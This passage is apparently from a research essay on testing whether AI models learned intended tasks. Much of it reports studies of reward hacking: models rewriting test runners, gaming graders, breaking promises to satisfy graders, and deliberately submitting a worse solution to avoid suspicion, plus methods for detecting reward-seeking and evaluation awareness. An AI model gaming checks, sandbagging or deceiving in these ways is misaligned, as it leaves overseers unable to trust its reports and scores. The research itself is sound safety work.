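The gap between 0.1 and 0.8 keeps many honest but buggy programs from counting. A program that passes 90 percent of the proxy tests and 40 percent of the gold tests probably solves part of the problem, and Beigi and colleagues call it "narrow-honest". But one serious bug could still push an honest program's gold score below 0.1.

The model first improved on both measures. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate, which was the training score, rose steadily to 0.86. By about step 164, a quarter of the model's programs were hacks, and that share later levelled off near 65 percent.

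At about step 180, when 40 percent of programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In each of three copies, they repaired two flaws and left one. After 60 more steps, these copies used the remaining flaw in 49 to 61 percent of their programs, depending on the flaw. That flaw accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all hacks.

This could, but need not, mean that the model had learned a general skill at finding flaws. If a few programs were already exploiting the remaining flaw, the covariance formula of Soubki and colleagues implies that further training would make such programs more common, even if the model didn't detect the change. To test for a general skill, the tester has to stop training the model and then give it a flaw that it never encountered during training.

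Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the gold reward. Hacks fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and eventually to 3 percent, while fully correct programs recovered towards 49 percent. After 80 steps, they switched back to the flawed proxy. Hacks returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps the first time.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first 164 steps also included learning to solve the problems. A better control would train a fresh model on the gold reward for the same number of steps and then give it the flawed proxy. All the copies also came from a single checkpoint. Still, 80 steps of training on the gold reward had clearly not returned the model to its original state.

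Beigi and colleagues also measured whether the model could recognise gaming. They showed it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The recognition score is the share of hacks for which the model did well on all three questions.

| Reward after step 180 | Hacks by the end | Recognition score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proxy | About 65% | 0.78 |
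| Gold reward | 3% | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 4–7% | About 0.15 |

Gold training nearly eliminated the hacks but hardly changed the recognition score, which was 0.74 at the switch. A high score doesn't mean a model is dishonest, since a good programmer who would never use a flaw could also explain it. But the score helped predict gaming. Among checkpoints with a hack rate under 5 percent, those with low scores had a rate of 5 percent twenty steps later, while those with high scores had a rate of 37 percent. The score's fall under random rewards is harder to interpret, because random training may simply have made the model worse at explaining code.

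### Why a clean result after repairs is weak evidence

Once the grader's flaws are fixed, a model can score well only by doing the task. A model that wants to do the task and a model that will use any flaw it finds should then behave alike, so tests with a repaired grader rarely distinguish them.

Suppose an honest model never hacks, while a model like the one trained on the gold reward hacks in 3 percent of its programs. The chance of no hacks in 20 independent programs from the second model is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. Twenty clean programs therefore favour the honest model by a ratio of only about 1.8. It would take about 91 clean programs to reach the ratio of 16 that a single good distinguishing case gave in the earlier example.

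A failure under a repaired grader is more informative. If developers stop training a model and then repair the grader, a model that depends on one trick will keep trying it and its score will drop. They should run this test before any further training, because training on the repaired grader can hide the habit within a few steps, as it did for Beigi and colleagues. A good score on this test is decent evidence that the model can do the task, but not that it would ignore a flaw in the grader.

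The tester may also wrongly believe that the grader is sound. *Maco-RL* found that models copied existing solutions, then removed the leaked project history and spare copies of the code, and protected the test files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic repair, in which a separate agent searched the training tasks for exploits and the developers fixed what it found. They repeated this until the agent found nothing more, though a stronger model may find other flaws.

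Similarly, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov built a set of training tasks and thought no single trick would work on all of them. Both models they trained found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests.

### Gaming on new tasks

Developers want to know whether a model that games one grader will game others, because they can never fix every grader. By 2024 there was some evidence that it might. According to Quan and colleagues, Denison and colleagues showed that models can progress from gaming evaluations to tampering with the reward itself, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues showed that gaming can carry over to tasks left out of training. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) then trained models on toy conversations in which an assistant gamed its instructions. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the trained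 models also gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones.

EleutherAI directly tested whether learning some exploits helps a model with others. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, trained models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new ones. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent. Asking a model to find flaws therefore tests whether it can exploit a new grader, not how often it would do so unprompted.

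These models learned from written examples. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, but those were very slow to learn gaming or never learned it, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their number puzzle with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to game the checker. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which gamed the checker. When reinforcement learning followed this training, several more models learned to game the checker, including one that did so in 96 percent of its answers, but Llama 3.1 8B still didn't.

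They next used HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding problems, to test three of the models that had learned to game. The table shows the share of programs the judge flagged as gaming, among those that passed the visible tests.

| Model | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, reached 17 percent. The models had mostly learned to alter the checker or the problem on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they copied answers from the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit graders.

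That may be right, but the untrained models already copied answers occasionally, so training may have strengthened an old habit. The share of passing programs that are gamed can also rise without more gaming. If 4 gamed and 96 honest programs pass, the rate is 4 percent. If training damages the model's ordinary coding so that only 6 honest programs pass, the rate becomes 40 percent. The tester should also report gaming as a share of all attempts.

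Other experiments found that gaming spreads unevenly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The model's gaming rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on impossible short problems, but only slightly on impossible tasks from real projects and on the mostly non-agentic prompts of *School of Reward Hacks*. Versions that had first learned written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to game coding tasks in training, but they gamed *School of Reward Hacks* less than the model without the rules.

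Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of exploitable tasks. After training, the models gamed unfamiliar tasks much more often and sometimes invented new exploits. But they missed exploits that seemed obvious to the researchers. In one maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward, but it usually didn't look. The few times it found the file, it exploited it. The models tended to try the first trick they thought of and then stop.

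Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of reusable tricks, with some inclination to use them. A general drive to get reward should have produced more uniform gains wherever there was a score to exploit. Their guess puts the models between the last two columns of the first table, and it means that a test for a general skill needs several new flaws, some close to the training flaws and some far from them.

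### Gaming and other misbehaviour

Learning to game may also change how a model behaves when there is no score to earn. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. The best-known result for gaming is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models in that study that learned to game Anthropic's own coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotage, cooperating with malicious people, and pretending to accept their training goals.

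Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models. Most of the models learned to game, but misalignment spread unevenly to other behavior. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to increase its own influence. A small Olmo model that had first read documents describing the exploits did this in 65 percent of trials in one run, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of a standard set of general questions. A control model, trained the same way but without the flaws, also became slightly more misaligned, so gaming may not explain all of the change.

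In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with wrong tests and described the possible exploits in the prompt. The model became more misaligned across their evaluations in runs where it learned to game the tests, but not in runs on a repaired version of the problems. When they also stated in the prompt that gaming was acceptable in this case, the model gamed just as thoroughly but stayed about as well behaved as models that had never learned to. So two models that game equally often can have learned very different things from doing so.

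Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread. Their models scored about zero on five of MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests and about 1 percent on the general questions. The exception was a test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both models could become broadly misaligned, since supervised training on bad examples had made them so.

One difference is that Yudelson and Ivanov never told their models that exploits existed, whereas Golechha and colleagues and Jose and Stastny did, through prompts or documents. But nobody told Beigi and colleagues' model either, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often as it learned to game. Yudelson and Ivanov also say their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. A commenter on their post said several private attempts to produce the effect had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results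 make the effect look more common than it is.

Tests for broad misbehaviour can't replace tests with a changed grader. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" before gaming a coding task, but automated audits of its general behaviour found no significant difference from the untrained model.

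## Testing a model that aims at whatever its grader rewards

Testing with a new grader exposes a model that relies on the old grader's flaws. But a reward-seeker works out what each grader rewards and does that, so it may adapt to the new grader and go undetected.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example learned to do whatever it believes will score well. A tester gives it a new project, then a new programming language, then a bug whose cause is six functions away. Each time, the agent infers that a working repair will score well, so it tries to make one. If it is as good a programmer as an agent that learned the intended task, the two will pass equally often at every distance. Every result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so collecting more results doesn't help the tester determine which task the agent learned.

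Real reward-seekers will sometimes guess wrong about what will be graded. An agent that thinks nobody will check a feature may leave it out and fail a hidden test. But more capable models should make fewer such mistakes, so ordinary transfer tests become less useful for detecting reward-seeking as models improve.

Adding distinguishing cases to training doesn't solve the problem either. It helped with the CoinRun agent because the game still rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. A reward-seeker behaves differently from a model with the intended aim only when it believes the grader rewards something the designers didn't want. If it is right, training strengthens the reward-seeking. When the two models behave the same way, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't correct the reward-seeker.

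Testing people rarely raises this problem in such a pure form. Students learn what a particular examiner likes, but they also do many things that nobody marks, and teachers can observe some of these. But reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only answers that a grader has scored, and a tester can't easily get the model to treat the next task as unscored.

### Planting a belief about the grader

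A model that learned the intended task and one that aims at whatever its grader rewards behave differently if they hold a false belief about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed.

The obvious way to change a model's belief about what its grader rewards is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model may doubt the statement or suspect a test. In one example, a model chose what users preferred because it thought graders would reward that. Anyone who looked only at its final choice would have counted it as loyal to users.

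Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented documents written as though some claim were true. They chose three matters of Python style with no right answer: whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a *comprehension* (a one-line form that does the same thing), whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code that hits an error should handle it and continue or stop immediately.

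The researchers first described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic graders give higher scores to code that uses comprehensions, while people who use coding assistants prefer loops. A language model extracted separate facts from the description and expanded them into news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents. There were about 4,600 documents on the graders' preference and about as many on the users', with roughly 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each set. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, without the documents in the prompt.

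The documents describe what the authorities like but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. If they did, the model might imitate what it had read. The researchers also matched the two authorities' documents for number, length and tone, so that neither authority would be more memorable.

Their measure, the *grader gap*, is

grader gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f).

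Here G is the grader, D is the other authority, and f is the feature, such as comprehensions. Each rate is the fraction of a copy's programs that have the feature. The table gives invented rates for three models, with users as the other authority.

| What the model follows | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
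| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A gap of zero is ambiguous. The model may ignore both authorities, or it may have failed to recall the documents while programming. It may also follow an authority the tester didn't include, such as OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave.

Two copies with opposite beliefs would still not be enough if the documents described only the grader. A model that reads that graders reward comprehensions might conclude that users probably like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the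 law, so it used comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the shift did not reveal whom it was trying to please. Documents that give the grader and the users opposite preferences block that inference, because a model that believes users want loops can't expect to please them by writing comprehensions.

For most comparisons the researchers convert the rates to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, before subtracting:

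Δ = log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. A feature that already appears in 90 percent of programs can rise by only 10 points, however strong the model's tendency to follow the grader. Going from 90 to 98 percent counts as 1.7 on the log-odds scale, whereas going from 45 to 55 percent counts as only 0.4. Since a rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent would give an infinite result, they add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to each count.

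### Results from an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was for training capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law as a control that should matter little to a programmer. These make six pairs, each with three style choices and two directions, so every checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

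Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic workspace and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

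The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out alone, because better recall would strengthen an existing preference for the grader but would not create a preference between two other authorities. The researchers separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chance to recall the documents, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

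Quotation marks are harmless, so they also measured honesty. In the promise-keeping task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the programming job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

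| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it trained on any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty then led it to keep its promise 91 percent of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. A tester who saw only the 91 percent might have concluded that the model was honest.

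With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the text said about the grader. Comparing the two copies of the model removes most of this effect, since both were trained on text about honesty.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs software tests, which would fail if it stopped using the tool, so it should promise not to use the tool and use it anyway. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small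 gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

These results all come from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model may only reflect a poor set-up. The failed replication is therefore a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that Olmo 3 has the intended aim.

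### Checking the method on models with known aims

The grader gap is useful only if it identifies what a model follows, and nobody knows in advance what o3 follows. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They put the model in workspaces where documents described the authorities' conflicting wishes, told it which authority to please, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the rewritten attempts.

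On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models was trained to please. The model trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. Across all four sets of tasks, the method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them.

The researchers' explanation is that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader from the start and that the training to please users was the least successful of the three. The model had moved towards users compared with the original. The explanation is plausible, although the researchers offered it after seeing the result. It suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size. If the grader's documents were more believable than the users', every model's gap would be too high, but the change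 from one checkpoint to the next could still be accurate.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The gap on comprehensions in short Python problems, averaged over users, leadership and European law, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that gamed tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with its larger increase.

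The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning only that trick would not explain why a model changed its coding style to suit the grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the training produced a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained versions of these two models to game coding tasks, but guessed that their models had learned a collection of tricks. The two accounts may be compatible, because coding style was tested on coding tasks, which are close to the training, and a model could satisfy graders there without doing so in conversation. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

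In the known cases, a small amount of fine-tuning may have produced a shallow habit of pleasing one authority, which could be easier to detect than an aim that formed over a long training run. Fine-tuning on the documents could also change more than a model's beliefs about the authorities, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning.

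### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to narrow learning by making training more varied, because a shortcut that works on one kind of problem brings little reward when there are a thousand kinds. But variety may also make reward-seeking more likely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

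For example, suppose a developer can score 100,000 answers, split evenly among the kinds of task. If a trick works on only one kind, training has up to 10,000 chances to strengthen it when there are 10 kinds, but only up to 100 when there are 1,000. If a strategy works on every kind, training has up to 100,000 chances to strengthen it in both cases, provided that strengthening it on one kind also strengthens it on the others.

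According to the covariance formula of Soubki and colleagues, reasoning about the grader should spread if it tends to accompany higher scores, even if the grader doesn't reward that reasoning directly.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes how reward-seeking can spread during training. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each group its own success rate. The group that succeeds more often becomes more common. Both groups also improve with practice, and the more common group gets more practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts with a higher success rate and the other group doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also dominate from an equal start if it improves much faster.

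Adding tasks favors reward-seeking because practice on one task carries over to others. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough. The number of tasks needed rose roughly in a straight line with the starting rarity when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer tripled the number of tasks needed, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply that number by nine.

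This result assumes that reasoning about reward improves scores on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Either assumption could be false. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a model may need the ordinary skills anyway. Knowing that the grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help much if the model can't write one, and working out what the grader rewards takes effort that could have gone into the proof. The toy model also treats the two kinds of skill as separate, so getting better at proofs without reasoning about reward doesn't help a model that does reason about it. Its author considers this unrealistic and expects that dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn.

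Varied training also favours general strategies other than seeking reward. Another commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful on many tasks. Trying to do what the designers intended is also a general strategy. We can therefore expect variety to remove narrow shortcuts, but not to determine which general strategy replaces them.

The possibility of reward-seeking limits what a tester can conclude from broad transfer. Suppose the tester starts with a 60 percent probability that the model learned a narrow proxy, 30 percent that it learned the intended aim and 10 percent that it is a reward-seeker. The model then passes a wide range of tests that a model with a narrow proxy would always fail and the other two kinds would always pass. The probability of the intended aim rises to 75 percent, but the probability of reward-seeking also rises, to 25 percent. The intended aim is still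 three times as likely as reward-seeking, and adding more subjects to the tests won't change that ratio.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. It differs from reward-seeking because a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. It is a problem when the model behaves better because it noticed the test.

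In the earlier example of a distinguishing case, a model that learned the intended task passed with probability 0.8 and a proxy-following model with 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 16. Now suppose that the proxy-following model recognises the test with probability *r*, and then behaves as well as the other model. Its probability of passing becomes

0.8*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*).

| Chance that the proxy-following model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of one pass |
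|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 16 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 72.5% | 1.1 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the model recognises the test cuts the ratio by more than half. Repeating the test may not restore the ratio, because a model that recognises one question from a set will probably recognise the others.

Published rates of awareness depend on what researchers look for. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, a checkpoint took such actions without writing about the grader. Searching a model's written reasoning for words such as "test" or "grader" would miss those cases.

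Some researchers therefore look at the model's internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a monitor that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. That figure isn't comparable with the ones for o3, which come from tests chosen to provoke such reasoning. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

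Awareness can also distort a score in unexpected ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions containing exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

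Making a test look more like ordinary use should make a model less likely to recognize it, but this doesn't help if the model thinks ordinary use might be graded too. Planted beliefs still work when the model thinks it is being graded, because the tester has changed what it believes about the grader, and a reward-seeker that suspects a test will act on that belief. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise had considered whether the task was a test of honesty, but it went ahead because it believed the grader would reward a finished program.

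The method fails if the model recognises that someone planted the belief. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs of this and found no clear cases, but they are uncertain whether this will hold for more capable models. Recall is already a problem, because models that could repeat the planted facts when asked didn't always use them during a task. The researchers suspect that this gets worse in complex environments. Most of their tasks were short programming problems, whereas developers most want to know about long, complex work.

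A large grader gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Some reward-seekers might treat approval as an end in itself. Others might seek it to protect a different goal, for instance by behaving well so that training doesn't change that goal. The two kinds would look alike as long as the grader could affect them. The second kind needs to reason about how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an open example of this reasoning. In environments that mentioned neither training nor future models, the model occasionally considered, without prompting, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

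## Testing what the model learns next

Most transfer tests judge a learner by its first answers to new cases. A tester can instead let the learner learn from some of the new cases, then measure how fast it improves or what rule it infers from them. Two learners that give the same first answers may differ a lot in what they learn next.

Bransford and Schwartz call the usual format *sequestered problem solving* because the learner, like a jury shut away during a trial, has no access to books, colleagues or feedback. The students who tried the doctor's problem after memorising the general's story worked this way. Bransford and Schwartz propose also measuring *preparation for future learning*, which is how much earlier learning speeds up or improves new learning. They point out that employers want new staff who can learn, and don't expect them to know everything already.

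### Plans to save eagles

Their example is a study they ran with Kay Burgess and Sean Brophy. Fifth graders and college students, none of whom had studied eagle protection, wrote statewide plans for protecting bald eagles. The college students spelled better, but both groups' plans were hopeless. No college student mentioned that baby eagles can imprint on the people who feed them, or that fledglings need tall towers from which to imprint on their future territory.

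The researchers then asked the students what they would want to know to make a better plan. The fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Judging by their plans alone, the college students seemed to have learned almost nothing useful here from years of extra schooling, but their questions suggested that they had learned to think about how animals depend on their habitat.

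The college students asked good questions, but the study didn't measure whether they would have learned faster from the answers. They were also much older, so the difference may not come from schooling. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes a later version with school principals. Only one, a former biology teacher, produced a workable plan. The others distrusted their own ideas, started looking things up online, and were making progress when the workshop ended. This comes closer to observing learning, but there were no scores or comparison group.

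Stopping after the first attempt can even give a result in the wrong direction. According to Schwartz and colleagues, people learning a second skill, such as using a new word processor, often do worse at first because of their earlier learning, then do better after several trials.

### A worked example inside the test

In a controlled experiment reported in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (2004), Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin asked ninth-grade students to compare results from different scales, such as a high-jump record and a long-jump record. Some students tried to invent a method themselves, while the others saw a method and practised it.

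All the students later took a test with a new problem that required standardised scores, which measure how far a result is from the average in units of the typical spread. Half the students in each group had a worked example of the method earlier in the test. The table shows roughly how many solved the problem.

| Earlier lesson | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test |
|---|---|---|
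| Saw a method and practised it | About 30% | About 30% |
| Tried to invent a method | About 30% | About 60% |

An ordinary transfer test would have produced only the first column of results, and the two lessons would have looked equally good. The second column alone would have shown that the inventors did better, but not whether they already knew how to solve the problem. With both columns, the tester can see that the worked example raised the inventors' success by about 30 points and did not help the others, so what the inventors had learned was useful only when they also had the example.

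Inventing may not be the best preparation in general, but the design doesn't depend on which lesson works better. TIE, a website for international school staff, describes later studies in which worked solutions seemed to prepare students better than inventing did.

### What a model makes of a little new data

The closest equivalent for a model is to fine-tune it on a few examples of a new task. Many rules will fit a few examples, so the model's answers to other cases depend on which rules it tends to favour. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bias to investigate what a model learned earlier, with a method called an *inductive bias probe*.

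The simplest version uses the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, with the task of predicting the next move. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that keeps track of the board should treat those sequences alike. The probe has four steps:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
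3. Have the copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

No single answer in step 3 is right or wrong, since a new board could have either label. The evidence is in the pattern across all the copies, which two measures capture:

- respecting state = P(same label, if two sequences lead to the same board);
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label, if they lead to different boards).

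The researchers rescale both measures so that a score of 0 is uninformative and a score of 1 is perfect. The probe uses both measures because a network that labels every input 0 would score perfectly on the first, and one that guesses at random would score perfectly on the second.

They also fine-tuned the networks on ordinary tasks, such as predicting whether black or white has more pieces. The table compares five kinds of network after training on Othello.

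| Network | Predicted moves that were legal | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on which colour has more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

All five models almost always predicted legal moves, but they differed greatly in how well they learned the new task. The RNN was wrong seven times as often as Mamba-2.

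The probe also suggested that the networks used a proxy, since they were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, because it had kept the information it needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

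However, the two measures poorly predict how well a network will learn. A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on them, no worse than the trained one, yet it reached only 75 percent on the new task. Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between the measures and performance on new tasks, but they don't state whether it is positive or negative. Recalculating it from their published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives values between −0.48 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so networks with better combined scores on the probe tended to do worse. The accuracy figures are easier to trust because they measure the new learning directly.

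### The orbit model

The method's best-known use is on planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. A model that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law.

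Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions at regular intervals. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

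F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first used the planets of our own solar system, and gave the model the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then ran *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for each of five samples, which they call galaxies. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

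As a check, they gave the same force data to a simple program, along with each planet's true mass, position and velocity. The program predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points in the data. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The poor predictions are better evidence than the formulas. The five samples were random draws from one set of test systems, so the formulas probably don't differ because the model has five separate laws. A formula search will return a formula for any set of numbers, and when the predictions are bad, small changes in the sample can change which formula it returns.

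They also ran a version of the Othello probe. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on 100 points labelled with a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. For any two points *x* and *y* they could then calculate

similarity = −(average over the copies of (prediction for *x* − prediction for *y*)²),

and compare it with the same figure for a program that knew the true quantities. If the model had organised what it learned in Newton's terms, the two figures would roughly agree. Instead, the model often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

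### Two objections

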